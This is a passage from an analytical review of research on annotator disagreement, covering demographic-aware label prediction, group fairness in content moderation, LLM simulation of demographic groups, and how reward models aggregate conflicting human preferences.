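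Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so the same annotators appear in training and testing. Their counts imply that this was true of virtually everyone in the hate speech test and about two thirds of the people in the toxicity test. With so many attributes per person, many profiles will be unique, and the model can again use them to identify individual annotators. Testing on annotators left out of training would detect this, but shuffling the profiles between people wouldn't, because a stranger's profile identifies someone just as well as their own.

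They also report that annotators with similar lists of numbers tend to share attributes, especially education, and conclude that these attributes are strongly associated with people's perspectives. But the model computes each list from those attributes, so two people with the same education would probably have similar lists even if the labels were random. Comparing the lists before and after training would be a better test.

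### Why averages can show what individual predictions hide

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the disappointing results to researchers testing predictions for individuals, where noise obscures any gain. They make the argument in a few lines of algebra.

Write one person's judgement of an item as y = p + ε, where y is 1 for "offensive" and 0 otherwise. Here p is the probability that someone with that person's attributes would call the item offensive, and ε is everything else, such as personal taste, mood or a misreading. Attributes can improve a model's estimate of p, but they can't predict ε. Now average over n people and let each letter stand for an average. If the model's average prediction is q, its squared error is

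(q − p − ε)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)ε + ε²

If the leftovers average out to zero and have nothing to do with the predictions, the middle term is zero on average. If they are also independent of each other, each with variance σ², the average of n of them has variance σ²/n. This gives

expected squared error = model error + σ²/n

Attributes can reduce only the model error. When 40% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, the residual variance is 0.24. If attributes reduce the model error from 0.012 to 0.002, the typical miss in estimating p, the probability of a yes, shrinks from 11 percentage points to 4.5.

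| People averaged | Noise (σ²/n) | Total error without attributes | Total error with attributes | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.242 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 17% |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 69% |

The attributes reduce the model's error by 0.010 in every row. That is a 4% reduction for a single person, which a researcher could easily overlook or dismiss, but it halves the error for an average of 30 people.

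This is a good argument against treating a null result on individuals as proof that attributes are useless, but it doesn't explain the 2025 experiment. Attributes helped there for known annotators but not for unknown ones. The noise is just as large for both, so something other than noise must explain the difference.

To see whether real models behave this way, Wang and colleagues compared three set-ups on D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES. In the simplest, a language model saw only the text. In another it also saw the annotator's profile, and in the last it also had to reason in writing about how someone with that profile might react. Nine models worked from instructions alone, with these average results:

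| | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Groups: balanced accuracy | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| Groups: squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Population: balanced accuracy | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 |
| Population: squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

(Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "offensive" and "not offensive" answers, so guessing scores 0.5.)

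As the algebra predicts, profiles barely help in predicting individuals and help more clearly with averages. The same pattern appeared in four models that the team trained on the task. Profiles slightly lowered these models' accuracy on individuals but cut their squared error for the population from 0.120 to 0.095, or to 0.075 with reasoning.

### What the population gains consist of

The gains were largest for the population as a whole, and those gains must come mostly from better estimates of how raters react overall, rather than from knowledge of how groups differ. When a model averages over everyone who rated a comment, the groups that are stricter than average and those that are more lenient cancel out. A model could therefore get the overall rate exactly right without predicting which groups object to which comments.

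Part of the improvement may come from how the models answer. Each prediction is a yes or a no, and at least the trained models always chose the most probable next word. Given only the text, such a model gives the same answer for every annotator, so its estimate of the population's rate is either 0% or 100%. In the running example, where 38% object, it would presumably always answer "no", for a squared error of 0.144. If adding profiles made the model switch to "yes" for 20 randomly chosen annotators in 100, the estimate would become 20% and the error would drop to 0.032, even though the model could not tell who objects. This would also explain why squared error improved so much more than balanced accuracy, which depends only on which side of the cut-off an estimate falls.

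In the baselines, the models estimate directly what share of the crowd would object, so their answers aren't limited to 0% or 100%. Adding profiles and reasoning still reduced squared error from 0.065 to 0.050 in the models working from instructions, so the effect isn't purely an artefact. Wang and colleagues found that models without profiles overestimate agreement. They predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object to 37% of items, when this was true of only 17% of items. With profiles and reasoning, the 37% fell to 26%. Telling the model that annotators come from different backgrounds seems to lead it to predict more disagreement. But about half of the improvement appeared only after averaging the estimates for different annotators, and averaging slightly different estimates usually reduces error, whatever makes them differ.

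Running the same models with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain depends on who the annotators are. The three set-ups don't include that control.

With written reasoning, the models could identify to some extent which groups are stricter across a whole dataset. They were much worse at identifying which comments a group would mind more than usual, where the best result was less than four percentage points above chance. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the models' predicted group differences with ones from another item chosen at random. This improved predictions for individuals in three of four cases, so the original differences can't have contributed much.

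### Which predictions attributes can support

Attributes are mostly redundant when a developer already has an annotator's past labels, because even a few labels show the person's judgement more directly. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social norms from what they had disclosed about themselves. Demographics were the most useful kind of disclosure, but five of the person's comments on similar matters worked better. Using all of a person's posts worked less well than using a few relevant ones. If a developer has only attributes and they improve predictions for known annotators, that improvement doesn't reliably indicate how well the model will predict other people's judgements.

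Demographic attributes improve predictions for new individuals only slightly, and the gain depends on the data. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) used a hate speech dataset with 11,143 annotators, far more than in most of the tasks above, and drew 1,400 different splits that held out both comments and people. Attributes helped most when the training annotators largely agreed with one another and the test annotators didn't. In one favourable split, attributes raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 (where 50 is chance), while shuffled attributes lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable split, the real attributes made no difference. Models can therefore learn something about new people from their attributes, but a developer can't know in advance how much a new set of annotators will disagree.

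Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses attributes mainly when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain. On new people and new comments, its best version gained 0.3 points over the text-only model. On POPQUORN, where the same annotators appeared in training and testing, it gained 4.2 points. They attribute the difference to POPQUORN's many contested comments and small number of training texts. That is reasonable, but POPQUORN's offensiveness task is also one of those in which rare profiles identified individual annotators. The 0.3-point gain is therefore the safer estimate of how much attributes add when the model has no training data from a person. It would be hard to justify collecting someone's race and education for so small a gain, and harder still to justify using them to make a decision about that person.

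The σ²/n argument favours estimating group averages, and a developer who needs rough estimates for millions of comments has few alternatives. But predictions for a group can improve for reasons unrelated to that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the predictions of 23 language models with the spread of ratings from real groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated the politeness of workplace emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Adding almost any demographic profile raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to everybody's. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from the average. Across the study's three tasks, profiles improved the predictions of five of the twelve instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and worsened the other five. They also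 moved predictions away from the ratings of some minority groups.

The trained models' best estimates of the crowd's overall rate were roughly as accurate as asking a random panel of six people. Pairs of annotators in Wang and colleagues' data agreed about two thirds of the time, which implies a variance of about 0.16 in people's answers to the same item. A panel of six would therefore have a squared error of 0.16/6, or about 0.027. The models' squared error was 0.037, of which perhaps 0.01 comes from noise in the ratings they were compared with. Estimates for a single group are unlikely to be more accurate, so for any comment important enough to argue about, asking ten members of the group will probably give a better estimate than the model.

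New populations are the hardest case and have the least evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other two, profiles with reasoning reduced the squared error for the population from 0.150 to 0.088, although predictions for individuals got slightly worse. This result is encouraging for estimating a new population's overall reaction, but the same doubt applies about where the gain comes from.

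They also trained one model on D3CODE after excluding several groups, including annotators from Oceania, from Brazil and over 50, and then tested it on those groups. It was about as accurate on individuals from the new groups as on those from familiar ones, but balanced accuracy was only around 0.55 for both, so there was little accuracy to lose. For population averages, the squared error was 0.070 on familiar groups and 0.122 on new ones. The test didn't include a text-only model for comparison, so it can't show whether the profiles helped with the new groups. A company launching in Brazil would need Brazilian annotators to check how well its model predicts Brazilian opinion, and it could also use their labels for training.

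## What fairness between groups requires of these models

Suppose the company hires its Brazilian annotators and ends up with a model that predicts Brazilian opinion fairly well. Whether the model treats Brazilians fairly is a separate matter, because "fair" can mean at least four things here:

1. Equal prediction error: the model predicts every group's judgements about equally well.
2. Faithful portrayal: the judgements that the model attributes to a group have the same average and the same spread as the group's real ones.
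3. A fair share of influence: each group's judgements count for as much as they should in the verdict on an item.
4. Fair outcomes: the verdicts serve the people who live with them, as readers or as authors, equally well.

These demands conflict even in the running example, where a comment offends 25% of group A and 90% of group B. A model that predicts exactly those rates portrays both groups faithfully. But its average squared error on individual answers is 0.19 for A and 0.09 for B, because A's members disagree more with one another. The model therefore fails the demand for equal error, even though its predictions for A cannot be improved. The only way to equalise the errors is to make the predictions for B worse, by predicting 59% instead of 90%. Training methods that concentrate on the group with the highest error have the same weakness, since that group may just be the most divided.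 Checking calibration within each group avoids this problem.

Equal error can also hide a biased portrayal. Suppose that, for every comment, half of each group objects. For group A, the model predicts 40% on some comments and 60% on equally many others. For group B, it always predicts 60%. The model is ten points off for both groups, but it makes B look more easily offended than it is.

Predicting a group's judgments accurately doesn't give the group any influence. Jury learning nearly closed the gap in error between Black annotators and everyone else, but whoever picks the jury can still choose no Black jurors. A group can also get good outcomes without any influence, for instance if an in-house expert deletes everything the group dislikes without asking any of its members.

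### How much each group should count

If a population has five groups, one with 1% of the people and four with 24.75% each, and each group's average gets equal weight, the smallest group determines 20% of the result. Each of its members then counts for about 25 times as much as a member of any other group. In a representative pool of 1,000 annotators, that 20% comes from ten people. If opinions vary equally within each group, the weighted result is as noisy as a poll of about 215 people.

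The obvious alternative is to give each person's feedback equal weight. *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, an essay in political philosophy, argues that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power, whether or not that produces better government. With equal weights, the developer also doesn't have to decide which groups exist.

Under majority rule, some groups lose every time. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule leaves members of persistent minorities politically unequal because it ignores the power that comes from numbers. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 comments offended only group B, whose members had the same vote as everyone else but lost all 30 times. Lowering the cut-off for removing a comment would help them and keep votes equal. But a comment that offends everyone in B and nobody in A gets only 20% of the vote, and a cut-off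 that low would also remove comments that merely annoy a fifth of everyone.

*Authority, Equality and Democracy* applies different principles of equality to deliberation and to the final decision. Annotation projects could do something similar by recruiting extra people from small groups, to learn their views accurately, and then weighting their responses down to each group's share of the population. This makes a small group's contribution to the verdict less noisy, but the group still loses the 30 votes.

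One argument for counting groups equally is that their members know different things. *Social Difference as a Political Resource* argues that including different social groups in decisions adds to the social knowledge available to everyone. On an annotation panel, one member may recognise a coded insult that the others miss. The essay also answers critics who say that arguments for including groups split the public into selfish interest groups.

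For annotation, the harder objection is that the weights depend on who writes the list of groups. If the developer splits the 1% group in two, there are six groups, and the combined weight of the same people rises from 20% to 33%. If the developer files them under "Other", their weight may nearly disappear. The argument from knowledge is also a stronger reason to hear from every group than to weight them equally, since one person can be enough to explain a coded insult.

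Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, studied a setting where each group sends one delegate to a council, much as some projects reduce each group to one label and then combine the labels. They asked which weights would give every individual equal influence. If people's preferences are independent of their group, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the group's size, which would give the 1% group 4.8% of the total weight. But if preferences divide along group lines, the fair weights quickly become proportional to size, which returns the group to 1%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give small groups extra weight because their preferences differ, since those differences remove the extra weight.

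A third option is to give more weight to the people a comment targets. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision, so people with no stake should have no vote. In their view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. In the running example, if the comment insults group B, the verdict becomes "offensive" once each member of B has more than 2.5 times the weight of a member of A. A developer can't determine from the principle alone whether being the target of an insult multiplies someone's stake by two or by ten.

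Its supporters also disagree about whether disadvantage should count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would adjust people's weights according to how well off they are. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, reject this and tie the weights to people's relative stakes in the decision. The first view might give a disadvantaged group extra weight on every comment that affects its members, while the second would do so only where its members have more at stake than other people.

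Listening to targeted groups doesn't always mean deleting more posts. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders labeled 27.5% of the posts differently. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but in posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

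Some of the 27.5% disagreement must be due to chance. If each rater had a 20% chance of calling a post toxic, two panels of three from the same group would disagree on about 19% of posts. The task also asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outsiders had to judge other people's feelings. But chance wouldn't explain why the direction of disagreement varies by group. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels should be the gold standard.

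That conclusion assumes that members largely agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have partly reclaimed. Their agreement was 0.15 for an anti-gay slur, 0.06 for an anti-Black slur and 0.21 for a slur against women, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, and participants were recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, but people with such similar careers might agree more than their communities do. Three members' labels are therefore a small sample from a divided group. This is a problem for treating a targeted group as having a single view, but it doesn't rule out giving each member a larger vote.

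*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends that annotators from targeted communities review content about those communities, without shifting the burden of moderation onto the people it harms most. Doing both at scale seems difficult, because the work requires these annotators to read insults about themselves.

Differences in stakes still seem the best reason to depart from equal votes. Extra weight based on stakes depends on the particular comment, whereas equal weights for groups depend on how someone drew up the list of groups.

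### Equal influence and unequal protection

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested how different shares of influence over moderation affect the people who read the comments. They analysed answers from 16,221 raters in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, who had also said whether each comment they rated should stay up. In each of 2,000 simulated runs, they drew 20 moderators, gave each comment to one who had rated it, and removed it if that person had wanted it gone. They then measured how much less toxic the remaining comments were according to each group's own ratings.

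As men's share of the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A pool matching the US population gave women a reduction of 17.5% and men 14.9%. But in all four realistic pools Chen and Lee tried, Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group (10.6% to 13.5%), even though Black raters asked for removal more often than White raters did. Other moderators evidently removed different comments from the ones Black users found most toxic. LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users also got less protection than others until about 40% of the moderators were LGB.

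These results may exaggerate how much moderators protect their own group, because each comment had only about five raters and the moderator was one of them. If a moderator's own toxicity rating also counts towards her group's score, removing what she dislikes automatically improves that score, especially for a group with few raters. This affects the simulations with larger panels less, because most panel members had never rated the comment and a model predicted their ratings. When five moderators voted, Black users remained less protected than White users until about 60% of moderators were Black, and LGB users remained less protected until about 70% were LGB. These thresholds are approximate because they depend on the predicted ratings.

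A group can have its full share of influence and still get a worse outcome. Equalising protection would mean giving Black moderators a majority of the seats, far more than they would get if either people or racial groups were counted equally. The measure of protection also covers only what readers are spared, and leaves out the harm of wrongly removing posts. When a moderator mistakes a reclaimed slur for an attack, the person who posted it may belong to the group the removal was meant to protect.

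### Broad categories and empty cells

Each of the four demands requires a list of groups. Broad categories are easy to fill with annotators, but their averages can hide large differences. If 90% of younger Asian annotators and 10% of older ones object to a comment, and the two age groups are the same size, the average for Asian annotators is 50%, which is far from the rate in either age group.

The natural fix is to combine attributes, but the number of cells multiplies. Occhipinti and colleagues used two genders, eight age bands, three racial categories and three levels of education. Their offensiveness task had 251 annotators and about 8.3 ratings per comment, which would divide up like this if people were spread evenly:

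| Attributes combined | Cells | Annotators per cell | Ratings per comment in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 126 | 4.2 |
| Gender and age | 2 × 8 = 16 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Gender, age and race | 16 × 3 = 48 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Gender, age, race and education | 48 × 3 = 144 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

Dividing annotators by all four attributes leaves fewer than two people in a typical cell, and for any given comment that cell is nearly always empty. This is the case even after Occhipinti and colleagues dropped the categories with too few annotators: non-binary people, Hispanic or Latino people, people who hadn't finished high school, and people aged 70 or over. Restoring them would give 3 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 480 cells, and ten ratings from each cell would require 4,800 people to read every comment. Researchers often leave the smallest groups out of the fairness analysis altogether. Chen and Lee also excluded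 non-binary respondents, who made up about 1% of their sample.

Bigger datasets give limited help because they tend to record more attributes, which divides people into more combinations. Xu and colleagues counted 2,523 combinations among the 17,172 annotators in the toxicity data, or about seven people each. Their own data on doctors' communication had 478 combinations among 589 people. Partial pooling can produce an estimate for a combination with almost no people in it, but that estimate relies mostly on data from people outside it. A model that adds up separate effects of age, race and gender will miss anything particular to older Black women.

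### Asking a language model to answer for the group

Sociodemographic prompting seems to offer a way around the shortage, since a language model can be prompted to answer as someone with any combination of attributes. In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues published a detailed test of whom this helps. They had 23 openly available models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. Each model rated every text without a profile and then with profiles naming one or two attributes. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five answers with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, matching each profile to annotators with those attributes.

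The score is 1 minus a quarter of the Wasserstein distance. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that is one step too high for everybody scores 0.75.

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Part of this is an artefact, because averaging ratings from more people per text gives a less noisy target. When the researchers kept one random rating per group, the racial gaps shrank. But every instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests) still matched White annotators better than Black ones, so leaving out the profile is not a neutral choice.

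Adding profiles improved the scores of base models, which have had no instruction tuning, for every group. For instruction-tuned models the average effect was close to zero, because gains for White, male, college-educated and high-school-educated annotators offset losses for Black, Asian, female and graduate-educated ones. The largest loss for a single attribute was for Black annotators, at 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the loss on offensiveness was 0.087, or about a third of a step on the scale. The gains did not hold when the researchers reworded the prompt as an interview, and profiles then lowered the score for all sixteen groups.

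They also compared how much each group's offensiveness ratings really differed from the average with how much the profile moved the instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference from all annotators | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
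| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models became noticeably stricter when told to answer as a woman. When given a Black profile, the models' ratings shifted in the same direction as Black raters' ratings, but about 50% too far.

This table is better evidence of stereotyping than the falling scores are. The instruction-tuned models evidently already rated comments as too offensive, because raising their ratings moved them further from people's answers. Even a correct increase of 0.052 for Black annotators could therefore have lowered the score by up to 0.052, so the exaggeration may account for less than half of the 0.074 loss. For women, a correct change would have been close to zero, so the exaggeration accounts for nearly all of the 0.035 loss.

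Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a prompted Llama was generally about as accurate for minority groups as for majority ones, with exceptions such as politeness ratings by people without a high school diploma. Both results can be true because Xu and colleagues measured error on individual ratings, where personal differences can hide a small bias in how a model portrays a group.

Opinion surveys give the most dramatic examples of exaggerated group differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation among simulated people as among real ones. Larger models did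 no better in either study.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most extreme model in Bang and colleagues' tests, made the gap between the parties 2.2 times its real size and the spread within each party 59% too small. If party explained 10% of the variation among real people, these two distortions would make it explain about 77% among simulated people. However, this model answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made the answers more consistent. Making answers more random restores some variety, but the simulated people then contradict themselves. For one model, the usual remedies left simulated people's consistency over time at 33% to 59% of the human level.

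Other studies also found too little variety among simulated people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than their real counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated answers were often very similar for groups that disagree substantially in real life. These findings are compatible with the exaggerated party gaps, because a model can overstate the differences it associates with a label such as "Republican" and miss differences that people write about less.

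Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, offer an explanation for both problems. Text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders, and training a model to predict likely text favours common answers over unusual ones. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the models answered questions about daily life and politics as a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of those groups more than the groups' own answers. For example, one simulated person with impaired vision, asked about immigration, mentioned being unable to see the border.

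They found no such imitation effect on annotation tasks, including toxicity rating, where identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. The political surveys therefore probably overstate the distortion to expect in toxicity ratings, and Occhipinti and colleagues' smaller numbers are the better estimate.

### Asking annotators who they are

Using real annotators avoids stereotyped simulations, but it requires asking them about their race, religion or sexuality. Detailed profiles can identify people even without their names. Xu and Jurgens also warn about misrepresenting people's identities and treating social categories as fixed traits.

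Consent is also a problem. Someone who agrees to label comments for an hour may not expect a model to keep predicting how they, or people like them, would judge comments they will never see. Developers can explain this use and let people skip questions, though those who do are unlikely to be a random sample.

A common argument is that disparities between groups can't be measured without data on people's demographic attributes. For example, the published data that Chen and Lee used on Reddit's moderators cover gender, age and education, but not race or sexual identity. Chen and Lee could therefore match their simulated pool to the moderators only on gender, age and education, and the data can't show whether few moderators are Black.

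Auditing for disparities between groups justifies collecting some demographic data, but much less than these models use. An audit needs attributes from only a sample of people, and only until the group averages are calculated. With about 400 people from each of two groups, it would detect a gap of ten percentage points on a question about four times out of five. A model that predicts individuals' labels needs attributes stored with every annotator's labels, and they add little to its predictions for new people. Fleisig and colleagues' questions about online experiences can replace some of these attributes in a predictive model, but not race in an audit of racial disparities.

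### Measuring a gap and saying what would be fair

Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive, reporting gaps between groups without specifying which outcomes would be fair. This criticism applies to most work on predictive models. Readers can't tell from a table of errors by race how small the gap should be, or whether error is the right thing to equalise. Judged by error, the perfect model of groups A and B would look biased against A.

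The criticism fits research on targeted groups less well. Suvarna and colleagues train and test their models on members' labels, which commits them to a view about whose judgement should count. Chen and Lee compare how much protection each group gets, which treats equal protection as the benchmark. Gordon and colleagues let whoever picks the jury decide whose judgement counts and recommend publishing the jury's composition, so their standard applies to the procedure rather than the result. These papers have standards but do little to defend them against the alternatives.

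Xu and Jurgens suggest adapting standards from the wider literature on fair machine learning, but this is difficult. Statistical parity requires a model to give a positive result equally often for every group. If a developer applied it to predicted judgements, the model would have to predict that groups A and B object equally often, erasing the disagreement it was built to capture. Statistical parity makes more sense for outcomes, such as how often a platform removes posts by authors from each group. Equal opportunity requires a model to identify true positives equally well for every group, so someone must first settle the disputed question of which comments are truly offensive.

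Another suggested test is whether a model preserves the pattern of who agrees with whom. That would be a good test of portrayal, but a developer could pass it and still ignore group B in every verdict.

A developer can at least commit to a standard before seeing the results, by naming the reference population, the weights and the largest acceptable gap in outcomes. If a platform had announced that votes from members of an insulted group count three times, 53% of the weighted vote would go against the comment in the running example, and the platform would remove it. People who disagreed could then argue for a different weight.

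## Combining conflicting preferences into one reward

Developers usually fit a reward model to everyone's comparisons at once, with a formula that contains neither votes nor groups. This leaves no obvious place to give some people's preferences more weight, as a platform that counts votes can do by counting some of them three times. The formula still determines whose preferences prevail when annotators disagree.

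### One reward for everybody

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a reward and predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

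The formula has no term for who is choosing. It assumes that everyone shares one underlying reward and that people disagree only because their choices are noisy. When they disagree for other reasons, fitting the model becomes a way of aggregating their preferences, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training.

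Combining conflicting preferences into one reward resembles the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best possible fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward or by Borda score gives the same order.

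This result holds under conditions that real training doesn't meet. The developer must know what share of people prefer each candidate response to each other one, and the model must be free to give every response any score. Real reward models learn from sparse comparisons, and their parameters tie the score of one response to the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a simple linear reward model can then rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are. Pooled training approximates Borda when the data are plentiful and the model is flexible.

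Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO also follows the Borda order.

### Three responses and three winners

Suppose group A makes up 70% of the annotators and group B 30%. They compare three responses, X, Y and W, and everyone always chooses the response they value more.

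| Response | Value to A | Value to B | Borda score | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 70% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| W | 0.65 | 0.65 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

X beats each of the others by 70 to 30, so it wins both a majority vote and the Borda count. Y has the highest average value, and W is best for whichever group does worse. More data wouldn't settle which option to choose, because the rules have different aims.

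A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives X, Y and W rewards of about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. It predicts that 64% of people prefer X to Y and 76% prefer X to W, but the true figure is 70% for both. A developer might attribute this misfit to noise. The rewards don't show that almost a third of the annotators consider X worthless.

Y loses to X because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Members of B lose 0.6 if they get X instead of Y, and members of A gain only 0.2, but each person contributes one choice.

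Noisier choices would reveal more about how strong people's preferences are, so careful annotators can leave the developer with less information. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the values in the table as rewards. Members of A pick X over Y only 55% of the time, while members of B pick Y over X 65% of the time. Y then wins with a Borda score of 51.6% to X's 50.2%. If everyone's choices become much more consistent, as if all the values were five times as large, X wins again, by 57% to 54%.

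Researchers measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value a rule achieves. Choosing X here gives a mild distortion of 0.74/0.70, or about 1.06. But Halpern and colleagues report that the Borda winner's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to how consistently people choose.

They also describe an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no single reward. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in pairwise comparisons. When people choose consistently, its worst-case distortion is about half the lower bound for Borda, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee lower distortion. It can also handle cycles, in which majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. But it wouldn't help group B here, because X beats both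 alternatives, so Nash learning would always choose X.

### Responses that nobody wants can change the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. If we add a response Z that group A values at 0.5 and group B at 0.3, everyone prefers Y to Z, but only group A prefers X to Z. X still leads Y by 70% to 67%. If we then add a paraphrase of Z that people value the same as Z, X stays at 70% but Y rises to 75% and wins, although no one's opinion of X or Y has changed.

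Paraphrases are common in this kind of data because developers sample the candidate responses from a language model that tends to give the same few answers in different words. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It works, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

Shirali and colleagues give an example that is even more sensitive to small changes. Two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the candidates. Raising the third response's share to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this sensitivity, because it comes from the mix of candidates.

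Halpern and colleagues say that Borda tends to favour compromises over polarising responses. But when everyone chose consistently among X, Y and W, Borda favoured a polarising response, and the compromise, Y, won only when there were also some bad responses for it to beat. A compromise can also win when it has little value to anyone. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, an equally large group strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1, against 1.33 for the others) but beat each alternative with 50.3% of choices. That is almost a tie, but reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in what the language model writes.

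Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. A 51–49 win then counts as much as a 99–1 win, because the majority vote discards the outvoted group's preferences on each comparison before training begins.

### What a 60–40 split can hide

Suppose 60% of annotators choose the first of two responses and 40% choose the second. Everyone might be undecided and lean slightly towards the first, or 60% might always choose the first and 40% always choose the second. If each person answers once and the developer pools the answers, the data are the same in both cases.

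The distinction matters when choosing a response, because undecided people won't much mind either one, while in the divided population any choice overrides some people's firm preference. The response with the higher average value can also lose the vote. If the 60% who prefer the first response gain 0.1 from getting it, and the 40% who prefer the second gain 0.9, the second has a much higher average value.

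*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML 2026) argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't reveal both how large the groups are and what each one wants, however many comparisons there are. In the paper's simulation of two groups with opposite preferences on five attributes, a single reward model fitted to both learned almost no preference on any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups, which means its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for a group.

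In another of the paper's simulations, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different. A developer who checked only the pooled error could therefore overlook a serious failure.

These simulations are a good warning, but they don't isolate the identifiability problem, because a model with one reward for everybody would mispredict opposed groups even if the developer knew who belonged to each. To address both problems, the paper recommends that researchers disclose the make-up of their groups, report results within each group, estimate how much the pooled data leave undetermined, and test how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

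Asking annotators to choose their favourite of three responses can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of annotators rank the responses X, Y, W and the other half rank them W, Y, X. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when asked for their favourite of the three, these annotators never choose Y, whereas indifferent annotators would choose it a third of the time.

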